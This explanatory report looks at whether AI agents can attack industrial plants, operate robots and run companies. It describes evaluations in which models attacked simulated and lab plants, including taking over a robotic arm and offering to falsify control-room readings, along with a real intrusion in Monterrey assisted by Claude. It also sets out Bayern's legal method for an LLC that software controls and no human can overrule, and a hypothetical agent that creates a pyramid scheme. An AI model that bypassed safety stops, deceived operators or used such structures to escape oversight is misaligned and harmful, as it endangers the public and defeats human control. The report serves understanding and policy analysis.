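In industry, the owner may want an AI system to advise operators or adjust equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine agencies in seven countries, covers the risks of doing so. A model of an industrial process can drift, so that it gradually stops matching the plant, and the system may bypass a safety process. An agent told to keep production running could do the latter without malice if it treated a safety stop as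 an obstacle.

### Counting exposed controllers

Owners of industrial equipment sometimes leave it reachable from the public internet, often without realising it. *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), from the measurement company Censys, reports roughly 134,000 exposed industrial hosts worldwide, where a host is a machine with its own internet address. About 94,000 of them (70%) are on consumer and mobile networks. Researchers often can't warn the owners of these devices because the registration data names only the telephone company. Early that year, Cybersecurity Dive reported, also from Censys data, that North America had roughly 38% of exposed industrial devices.

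The trend is harder to establish. *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (Censys, 2024) gave a higher number in November 2024, but it counted services, and one host can offer several, so the apparent fall of 11,000 may not be a real decline. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, reviewed 2025 for Bitsight, another company that scans the internet, and called the counts flat but warned that the risk was growing.

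Scans count a host if it answers a query in an industrial protocol, but an outsider may not be able to change anything on it. The device may let strangers read a temperature but not set one, or it may require a password. It may also be a honeypot, a decoy that researchers put online to study intruders. Shadowserver's *Accessible ICS Report*, which notifies network owners of exposed industrial devices, says its scans don't check for specific vulnerabilities. It advises owners to block access unless the device is a honeypot.

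It is also hard to judge from a count what would happen if someone gained control. One controller may run a town's pumping station and another a fan in a car park, and either may have physical protection that no scan can detect. Scans also miss equipment behind a company's firewall, which an intruder might reach after breaking into the office network. The number of machines that an agent could misuse could therefore be higher or lower than 134,000.

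### Models on simulated plants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated network called "Cooling Tower" to measure how well a model can carry an attack through to industrial equipment. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both failed to complete it. AISI cautioned that Mythos's failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the parts of the simulation that involve ordinary office IT.

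AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) in these experiments and thinks performance would probably keep improving with a larger budget.

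The simulation is easier to attack than a real plant in some important ways. The model starts with access to the network. AISI also notes that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models aren't penalised for setting off alerts. An attack that a utility's staff would quickly notice can therefore succeed in the test. AISI is adding active defences to its future evaluations.

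Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting company that does much of its work for the government, tested AI models in a setting closer to a real plant, with real equipment. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia contained hundreds of office and industrial devices, including controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that models achieved all eight attack goals. In one run, a model took a little over 16 minutes to get past the network's outer defences and start acting in the part that controls the machinery. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

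People gave the models the boundaries of the network and some general directions, but no engineering documents, and approved each exploit and each action that could have a physical effect. Booz Allen used two leading models and would not name them, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The company also chose the objectives and the laboratory. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, rightly calls for independent replication before anyone decides how widely the results apply.

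The protections sometimes worked. Firewalls and divisions within the network slowed the models or blocked some actions, one controller at first refused a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start on one run. The models often found another route, but in a working plant each failed attempt would have given staff another chance to notice the models.

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, connected Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, to a simulated water treatment plant and had it recreate attacks to help defenders. They estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. They had built some of the model's tools in advance, so the time saved partly reflects their preparation. Repeating an attack faster lets defenders learn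 sooner whether a repair to the defences has worked.

Models do far better when they only have to write a plan. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems and judged their attack plans. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). But Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, so a plan that looks sensible can still fail when someone tries it.

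None of these tests shows how today's strongest models would do against a well-defended plant. The closest evidence is about computer networks in general. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on simulated network attacks but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Many small utilities are far from fully hardened. In May 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic cybersecurity requirements.

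### Break-ins at real utilities

The clearest published case of a model looking for a way into industrial equipment comes from a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown intruder entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude survey it. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how Claude found a server that linked the office network to the operational side and identified it as important, although the intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment. Claude then tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the control environment, so the intrusion apparently had no physical effect.

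Dragos examined over 350 files from the break-in, most of them scripts the AI had written, so it could follow the model's part in unusual detail. Dragos concluded that the model contributed speed and general knowledge but no new way to attack industrial systems. The intruder also used OpenAI's models to analyse data. OpenAI confirmed this and banned the accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

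In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two of the three against operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity and drinking water. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports no major disruption and names no victims or attackers. The Swiss cybersecurity agency said that IT systems were compromised, but a water company's IT includes e-mail and billing as well as anything connected to a pump, so the announcement doesn't confirm that an agent operated any equipment.

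Other attackers did cause physical effects in 2026. In late July, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Cheek (2026) reports in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* that they disabled computerised controls in the city of Braham and briefly shut down its well and treatment plant. Over about six months, attacks on water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states caused flooding and loss of pressure. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that groups linked to Iran are suspected of attacking the American water systems. Another attack stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. In France, hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration, spoiling food and starting fires.

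By mid-October, nobody had publicly attributed the American or British attacks to AI, and the account of the French one doesn't mention AI. That doesn't rule out a model's help. Italian officials warn that each action by an attacking agent can look like normal traffic, and a pump records the command it received but not how the sender came up with it. Investigators could describe Claude's role in Monterrey because they recovered the intruder's files, but they may not be able to do that in other cases.

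### Control of a device and control of a process

An agent that can switch on a pump may not know what effect that will have. A plant's process depends on many devices, and on pressures, temperatures, delays and the habits of the staff. To cause a particular result or avoid an accident, the agent has to know how these affect each other.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but that most attackers don't understand the machinery. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder destroyed a refrigeration system's compressors by changing the system's settings. The replacements did not match the originals, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. By contrast, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants contained an error that made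 it delete itself before doing anything, and its author had never finished the part meant to operate the equipment.

Language models make part of this knowledge easier to get. They can explain how a refrigeration system works or summarise a manual in minutes. They are less likely to have current details about a particular plant, such as that one of two identical pumps is out for repair or that somebody relabelled a valve last spring. An agent might find some of these details in files on the plant's network, but only the staff know the rest. Missing details also limit a well-meaning agent, which may follow the manual for a pump the plant no longer has.

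Many plants also have safety interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. A microwave oven has one that stops it from running with the door open. In a water tank, a float switch can cut the pump's power when the water gets too high, whatever the controller commands. This works best if the switch is wired directly into the power supply. A limit set only in the controller's program gives less protection, because anyone who can change the program can change the limit.

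Slow processes give people time to step in. Suppose a tank has room for another 60 cubic metres of water and its pump adds 30 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses. Even with no float switch, someone who turns on the pump has to keep it running for

60 ÷ 30 = 2 hours

before the tank overflows. An operator who sees the level rising can drive out and turn the pump off by hand. In Muleshoe, Texas, nobody stopped it in time in January 2024, and a tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes after attackers got into its control system. A compressor may allow only seconds, so it needs automatic protection.

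Manual override lets staff disconnect the remote controls and run the equipment themselves. Staff did this near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, when attackers got into the controller of a station that pumps water to two townships. American rules require gas-pipeline operators to rehearse a similar fallback. Manual override works less well if a site has no staff, or if two people now do the work of six and have to visit several sites at once.

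Operators also have to know that something is wrong. In one of Booz Allen's tests, a model took over the control-room display and wrote that it could make the screens show false readings. It did not deceive a real operator, but operators who trust false readings may leave the pump running for the whole two hours. A tank gauge that doesn't depend on the network would give them a second reading if someone went to look at it.

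## Can an agent operate robots directly?

A robot can go to different places and handle different objects, so an agent that controls one could do some errands it would otherwise have to pay a person to do. Language models can now use robots to do simple jobs, and the best ones set up an unfamiliar robot faster than people do. Models still often fail when a job requires careful handling or a good memory of where things are.

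### Planners and movement models

Engineers usually connect AI to a robot in one of two ways. In the first, a language model plans the job and calls the robot's ready-made skills, such as walking forward, turning or driving to a point on a map. Suppose the village hall had a small robot and the secretary asked her agent to check that the back door was shut. The agent might send the robot down the corridor, request a picture, see that the camera was facing a wall and tell the robot to turn left. The robot's own software would control the movement of its legs or wheels.

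The second design uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" directly into movements. Developers train it on large datasets, often including recordings of robots at work, and usually train it further for the particular job.

A general agent typically needs the first design because it is too slow to move the joints itself. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Anthropic, estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second. Language models manage one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. In the time a model takes to produce one command, the robot needs between

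83 × 2.5 ≈ 208 and 83 × 5 = 415

of them, so it would fall over while the model was still choosing the first. The researchers paused their simulator between commands to remove this handicap. Even so, no model got a simulated humanoid up from the floor.

Slow decisions matter less if a ready-made skill keeps the robot upright. An agent can also use a VLA as one of its skills. Google DeepMind (2026) released a planning model and a VLA in July. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks lasting several minutes, while the VLA controls the robot's body, including a humanoid's fingers. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, developers can give the planner a VLA or a navigation system as a tool.

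### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much its Claude model could help people who knew little about robots (*Project Fetch*, 2025). It randomly divided eight of its staff into two teams, only one of which could use Claude, and asked each to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Both teams started with the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own control program, and finally tried to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

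The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot's sensors. The other team believed some incorrect advice online and abandoned the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint.

Only two teams took part, for a single day, so luck could explain a good part of the difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

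The team with Claude also nearly hit the other team with its robot. They told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. An agent could make the same mistake in a building where nobody was close enough to stop the robot.

Models have improved a lot since then. Before the 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 had tried the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could do most of the programming by itself. It took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to complete four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next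 task.

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but couldn't nudge the ball back accurately. People with a handheld controller managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball rolling off course and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably do the same with more time and better scaffolding.

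### Finding the way through a building

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on practical jobs, connected language models to a simpler robot, a robot vacuum. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on parts of a household errand, such as finding a package containing butter and delivering it. The researchers wanted to measure planning separately from a VLA's motor skills. The models chose from simple actions, including "go forward", "rotate" and "navigate to coordinate", according to the company's informal account, *LLM robots can't pass butter*.

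The best model scored 40%, while people scored 95% on average. Models struggled most with planning routes in several stages and with social understanding, such as waiting for a person to confirm that she had taken the butter. The company also reports that when staff asked the robot to clean the office, it kept driving off the stairs.

These scores are more than a year old and come from models that their makers have since replaced. The 2026 results are better but still uneven. Berman and colleagues gave models 11 navigation tasks with a simulated robot dog that could already walk. The tasks included searching for a red sphere, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after the markers along the route had vanished. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 38 to 40 out of 100, depending on its settings, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 54. The tasks differ from Butter-Bench's, so comparing the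 two sets of scores doesn't show how fast models have improved.

Models mostly lost track of where the robot was. A compass reading improved performance in every configuration in the study, while several kinds of extra visual information made little difference. When the researchers gave models a map of a long course and had them plan every command in advance, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed the course once, even after 20 practice runs.

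The researchers also tried a real robot dog, and no model managed a full loop of the office corridors using only the camera. Some walked past an opening where they should have turned. Opus 4.6 walked into a small rubbish bin that it had judged to be out of the way, then dragged it along for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until somebody stopped the robot. The trials were informal, with too few runs to give failure rates, but they show why someone usually has to stand nearby.

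Drones can fly over stairs and rubbish bins, but they still need a good map. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs tested 15 models on finding and following a person in an office. It divided the job into five parts and compared each model with software that its staff had written with the help of coding agents. An Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, did best, but Andon Labs ran the benchmark without giving Anthropic access to it.

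Fable 5 matched the staff's software on four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but its average run did so on only three. On the real drone, it followed the person better than the staff's software did, but its map of the office was poor, and it flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Across the models tested, the best runs were about six months ahead of the average ones, but the average is a better guide to how a single attempt will go.

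### Picking things up

Two 2026 studies used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robotic arm. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, an unmodified Claude agent built for software work succeeded 84.9% of the time. In experiments by Berman and colleagues, models that moved the arm directly succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time.

The first agent could read the simulator's internal state, while the models in the second study had to find the objects in camera images. The setups differed in other ways, but Berman and colleagues found further evidence that locating objects was a large part of the problem. They let models move a cursor over the gripper's camera image to learn what was at a point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. A real kitchen has no internal state to read, so the 84.9% is a poor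 guide to how well an agent would do with an arm and a camera.

A VLA can supply some of the missing skill. In another experiment, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. This greatly increased every language model's success rate on the familiar tasks, but MolmoAct did even better on its own because the language models kept overriding good moves. Supervision helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all on its own. With Mythos Preview supervising, a significant share of attempts at these tasks succeeded.

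Most errands are unfamiliar in this sense, since the robot has never seen the room or the objects in it. *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the evidence for 14 jobs in factories, homes and outdoors. Rivière and Denain, who wrote it, found that developers rarely show robots coping with new objects or places, and they warn readers not to assume that robots can. One exception is Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose model folded 50 new items of laundry in a new home. The company reports 95% success with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans. On a separate set of difficult chores, such as opening a lock with a key, its robots succeeded about 52% of the time.

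The review relies heavily on demonstrations that companies chose to film, so the robots might perform worse in other settings. It also dates from February 2026, before the release of today's strongest language models. In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT computer scientist Isola (2026) argues that these newer models are starting to overcome doubts about their speed and spatial understanding. If they do, he expects robot intelligence to spread quickly, because a model in the cloud could direct any connected robot without new hardware. Isola bases this on recent demonstrations and accepts that robots run by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems.

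### Getting hold of a robot

An agent can get access to a robot's planning software far more easily than to a robot. Developers can use Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 through an API, but they have to supply the robot. They can join a waiting list for the vision-language-action (VLA) model, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

Some robots are cheap enough for a small organisation to buy. Rivière and Denain list Unitree's G1 humanoid at $13,500 and 1X's household humanoid, Neo, at $20,000. An agent with enough money could order one. Somebody would then have to unpack the robot, charge it, connect it to the agent, and pick it up when it fell.

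Leasing a robot spreads its cost over time. Under "robots as a service", the supplier usually keeps ownership and handles repairs, and the customer pays by the month or for the work done. 1X also offers its Neo robot for $500 a month. Such arrangements suit a warehouse with steady work better than an agent that needs something moved once.

A person may also be operating the robot remotely. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that people had to operate them remotely in many unusual situations. A 1X demonstration in which Neo watered plants does not appear to have been autonomous either. If an agent sends a job to a robot like this, a person may do it through the robot's cameras and arms. That person is an intermediary who can refuse, like any other hired worker.

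Companies with many robots use fleet-management software to assign jobs, plan routes and send machines to charge. A hospital's ordering system might send this software a request to move a trolley from the pharmacy to a ward, and the software would pick the robot. An agent working for the hospital could make the same request through the software's API if the hospital gave it an account. The agent could order the delivery but not drive the robot itself. An outsider would first need the hospital's permission.

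Customers can already buy some kinds of robot work through software, such as experiments in cloud laboratories and meal deliveries. Georgia Tech's Robotarium, which opened in 2017, lets outside users upload their own programs to small wheeled robots, but those robots stay in the laboratory. Booking a general-purpose robot for an hour in an ordinary town is much harder, because the supplier would need a robot nearby, a way to get it to the address and someone responsible for any damage. For now, an agent that wants such a robot generally has to use one its principal leases or find an owner who agrees to do the job.

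### Why millions of robots give little reach

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024. Humanoid robots are far rarer. The market-research company Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025.

Most industrial robots could not run an errand even if their owners let an agent use them. Rivière and Denain note that the large majority follow scripted routines or have a human operator. A typical example is an arm, bolted to the floor, that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An agent with access to its controller might be able to start or stop its program but could not have it carry a box across the street.

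Amazon has deployed more than a million robots in its warehouses, most of them with limited autonomy. Vulcan, one of the more capable, picks varied goods at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and can barely move around. An agent that orders a mug may unknowingly cause a warehouse robot to move, but Amazon's software decides which robot moves and where.

Humanoids can walk and use their hands, so each one could in principle do many more jobs than a welding arm, though it may not be worth using. Anthropic estimates in an index that robots can already do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3%.

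### Taking out the rubbish

Suppose that after the summer fair, the village hall's bin is full. Somebody has to take out the bag, tie it and carry it to the container outside. The agent could offer a local person $25, the median advertised pay on RentAHuman in February 2026. Or the association could have a Neo for $500 a month, which would cost as much as hiring someone for

$500 ÷ $25 = 20 errands a month.

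If the association bought the robot for $20,000, it would need 800 such errands to recover the price, not counting electricity and repairs. A hall with one fair a year will never have that many, but a hotel that empties 40 bins a day might recover the price within weeks if the robot could do the job.

Rivière and Denain found no robot that had demonstrated the whole job of taking out the trash. Tesla's Optimus picked up a bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin, but did not take it out of an indoor bin, tie it or carry it anywhere. Loki's robot took a bag out of a building, using a lift, at about a tenth of a person's speed. It has only one arm and can't tie the bag. The agent would therefore need a person for part of the errand, and explaining the robot to that person would take longer than having them carry the bag out.

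People are also less predictable. They may not apply for a job, or may accept it and not show up. A charged robot already on site is available at three in the morning, when it would be hard to hire anyone. But if the only robot is in the next town, someone has to drive it over.

If the bag contains a stack of unopened letters, a hired person may well stop and ask whether the association really wants to throw them away. A robot using a ready-made skill for carrying bags won't ask on its own. The agent could ask if it looked at a picture of the bag and recognised the letters as important, and so could a remote operator. But if the agent has misunderstood the job and the robot runs without an operator, nobody at the hall will notice the mistake before the bag is in the container.

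## Can an agent own a company, sign contracts or be held responsible?

A robot lease needs a customer who can be legally bound by it. Somebody must be liable if the robot breaks a neighbour's window or the monthly payments stop. The law gives this role to legal persons, which are the humans and organisations, including companies, that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI agent is not a legal person, and the law treats it as software that somebody owns or licenses.

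An agent's legal status hardly matters when it orders a banner or a courier trip, because it uses its principal's account. It matters more for physical work that continues for months. A lease needs a tenant, an insurance policy needs a policyholder, and a council issues a market permit to a named applicant. A business also needs a bank account and has to register as an employer before it pays staff.

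Like an AI agent, an unincorporated village club in England is not a legal person, so a few members usually sign its lease in their own names. An agent's principal can sign contracts for it in the same way, or can form a company and let the agent run it, as Andon Labs does.

### Forming a company online

Suppose the association's mugs sell so well that the secretary wants to form a company to rent a small shop. Her agent can choose a name, fill in the forms and pay the fee through an online formation service, but it will have to name at least one human. The table compares a Delaware limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members, with a private limited company in the United Kingdom.

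| Stage | Delaware LLC | UK private limited company |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the company | An organiser signs, and can be another company | The first shareholders sign, and can be other companies |
| Receiving legal papers | A registered agent with an address in the state, often a specialist firm | A registered office |
| Naming who runs it | Not required in the filing | At least one human director with a verified identity |
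| Getting a tax number | A human "responsible party" | The tax office issues one after the company is formed |
| Opening a bank account | The bank normally identifies a human who controls the company, and any major owners | The bank checks the company, its directors and any major owners |

In the United States, the first human an agent's company must have is usually the responsible party, someone who controls the company or its money. The tax office requires this person's name before it issues an employer identification number, which the company needs to hire staff.

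For a short time, most small American companies also had to tell the Treasury which humans owned or controlled them. In March 2025, the Treasury dropped this requirement for companies formed in the United States and kept it only for certain foreign companies registered to do business there. The Treasury no longer collects this information from American companies, but the change did not affect the bank's checks.

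Britain, by contrast, has required new directors to verify their identity since 18 November 2025, either with Companies House, the company register, or through an authorised firm. Existing directors got a year to comply. The rules also cover people with significant control, such as someone who owns more than a quarter of the shares. An agent can prepare the filing, but the secretary or another human has to pass the identity check and accept a director's legal duties.

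### A company with no human members

Some lawyers argue that the humans could leave once the company exists. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined such a company in a 1986 book, according to JURIST. It replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back all its shares, and outsiders would hardly notice the difference.

The law professor Shawn Bayern turned this into a legal method. Software can get "basic legal personhood or at least a very close surrogate of it", wrote Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, because LLC law is so flexible. In a longer essay, Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

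1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's private rulebook, which requires it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The software still isn't a legal person. The LLC owns the property and signs the contracts, but the software makes the company's decisions. An agent in this position could rent the mug shop in the LLC's name, and no human would have the right within the company to overrule it.

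The fourth step is the weak one. Under a widely used model statute, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that an LLC without members stops being an LLC. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's working rules, and that Virginia allows an LLC to start without members and sets no default time limit for finding one.

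He also offers two ways around the dispute. The founder can create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Or the LLC can keep human members who are practically unable to act. In his example, an LLC has 1,000 members scattered around the world, any decision needs 990 votes, and 20 members have agreed in advance to vote no. At most

1,000 − 20 = 980

members can vote yes, so the software stays in charge.

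LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that an LLC can last without members but accepts that the pair would work. To test whether a corporation needs a human board of directors, he also formed BA 230 Corporation in Delaware with a certificate that replaced the board with an LLC, and the state accepted it. This is modest evidence, because a filing office does not decide whether a structure will survive a lawsuit, and a human law professor set up the company.

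LoPucki thinks such companies would be dangerous. He expects them to do best in crime, because software can't be imprisoned, and he blames governments that compete to sell company registrations while asking few questions. Bayern thinks the law should deal with the harm a company does, whoever runs it. An LLC run by software can still be sued, and the state can fine or dissolve it.

LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found them mostly less receptive to the method. Britain's requirement for a human director blocks the simplest version there. Bayern, Burri and colleagues looked for similar structures in British, German and Swiss law.

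### Courts, tax offices and banks

A court might refuse to recognise such a company, but Bayern asks how the case would reach court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. It is hard to say what harm the LLC has done them, or who should get the house if a judge dissolves the LLC. Even after dissolution, the LLC would continue to exist while somebody sold its property and settled its debts. Bayern adds that only one state has to permit the structure, since other states generally respect the internal rules of a company formed elsewhere.

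Tax offices and banks are a bigger obstacle because they can ask for a human without having to win an argument about company law. When the founder leaves, the tax office expects the company to report a new responsible party, and a bank that reviews the account will want to know who controls the company. The LLC can either name somebody with real control, who can then overrule the software, or give a false answer by naming somebody without it. LoPucki describes the same dilemma for software trying to control a company listed on a stock exchange, and concludes that the software could hide what it is only by committing securities fraud.

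Bayern accepts that people could lie about who the members are. Lying would make the company harder to detect, but it would also give prosecutors a human to pursue.

An LLC that held only cryptocurrency could pay for computing and small jobs without a bank account, at least for a while. Running the mug shop would be harder. The landlord might ask for a personal guarantee, in which a human promises to pay if the company doesn't, and insurance, wages and business taxes would raise further questions. A company run by software therefore seems most practical for small purchases, which an agent can already make through an ordinary account without needing a company.

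### Laws on AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws might not stop Bayern's method, in which the LLC is the legal person and the AI only makes its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to block this method too, by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

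According to Reyes (2021), several states amended their business laws to accommodate businesses run by code. Wyoming, for example, recognises LLCs whose members govern them through programs on a blockchain. Bayern's LLC, by contrast, would have no members.

Arbel and two co-authors (2026) propose a compromise called the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Every action would be traceable to a human owner. The company would also hold the computing power and money that its AIs need, so a fine would reduce what they could do. Arbel expects AIs to share control only with others that have the same goals, which would make each company act consistently and respond to the threat of liability. This is a prediction about future AIs, and today's agents may keep pursuing a task regardless of the company's bank balance.

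### When software agrees to a contract

An agent can make a binding contract for its principal without having a company. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human looked at the terms. A federal law from 2000 requires the software's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds.

Both laws call the software an "electronic agent", but it is not an agent in the older legal sense. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. The result for the principal is still much the same. If the secretary tells her software to buy mugs and it orders 200, the association has bought 200 mugs, and she can't cancel merely because she never saw the order.

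Courts have ruled on contracts that no human chose. In 2017, a program run by a company called B2C2 sold cryptocurrency on a Singapore exchange at about 250 times the market rate after the exchange's systems failed. The exchange reversed the trades, and the courts held that it had no right to. Since programs don't know anything in the legal sense, the Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the code. That test will be harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes the rule that leads it to make a particular offer.

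A business also can't blame its software for a wrong answer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The law is less settled on purchases that nobody approved. If the agent orders the banner when the secretary wanted only a draft, the shop will say that it received an ordinary order, and she will say that she never authorised one. Her case is weaker if she hangs up the banner. A 2024 United Nations model law offers countries an optional rule that would stop the shop from relying on the order if the party the agent acted for could not reasonably have expected it and the shop should have known that. But few shops could tell from a normal banner order that it was unexpected.

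### Hired people who do not know the purpose

A contract usually needs only a party it can bind, but most serious crimes also require a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, by the legal researcher Joshua Krook, examines what happens, mainly under English law, if an agent organises a crime through hired workers who each know only their own part.

Under a long-standing rule of criminal law, the innocent-agent rule, someone who gets an unknowing person to carry out a crime is as guilty as if he had done it himself. ("Agent" here means the unknowing human.) In Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder, but the wife was not. A worker who knows the plan is not an innocent agent, and perhaps neither is one who suspects it and deliberately avoids asking.

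Krook applies these rules to five scenarios. The table shows who would be criminally liable in each. The AI agent itself never is.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turns to crime during a lawful task | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user wants the crime | Yes | Possibly | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
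| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| A team of agents hires the workers | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

From this, Krook concludes that there is a "responsibility gap". Of 20 outcomes, someone is clearly liable in one, may be liable in ten, and is not liable in nine. But these figures count parties, so they don't show how many crimes would go unpunished. Five of the nine belong to the AI agent, which, like any tool, can't be guilty in any scenario. By this count, a crime with one guilty user and a dozen innocent helpers would look worse than one with no helpers, though the law can deal with both.

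The scenario with an unknown user is mainly a problem for the police. If they found the user and could prove his intent, he would be guilty. Better records of who runs an agent would help, while redefining guilt would make no difference.

### If the principal can be found

The first case is the hardest. In Krook's example, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money", and it creates an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people on Fiverr to set up a company and organise meetings, and the user is shocked when he finds out.

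If the police know who he is, his guilt depends on what he intended and knew. If he wanted a pyramid scheme, the innocent-agent rule makes him guilty even if no worker understood the plan. If he realised that the AI agent might well break the law and let it continue, he was reckless, which is enough for some offences but not for all. Once he discovers the scheme, he can no longer claim ignorance, and if he leaves it running and keeps the money, he has chosen to take part.

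If he honestly didn't know about the scheme, there may be nobody to convict. A human manager who built it for him would be guilty, but software can't be. This gap is much narrower than nine outcomes in 20. The company in the example would probably need a human director as well, and a director who never asked what the company did could be held responsible.

The victims may still be able to recover their money by suing the user for negligence, if he failed to take reasonable care. Krook thinks this is difficult because users can't foresee what an agent will decide, but courts usually ask whether a person could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not every step that led to it. Someone who gives an agent a bank card, a vague instruction and a month without supervision may struggle to argue that financial harm was unforeseeable. Krook accepts that this argument will also get harder to make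 as people learn more about how agents fail.

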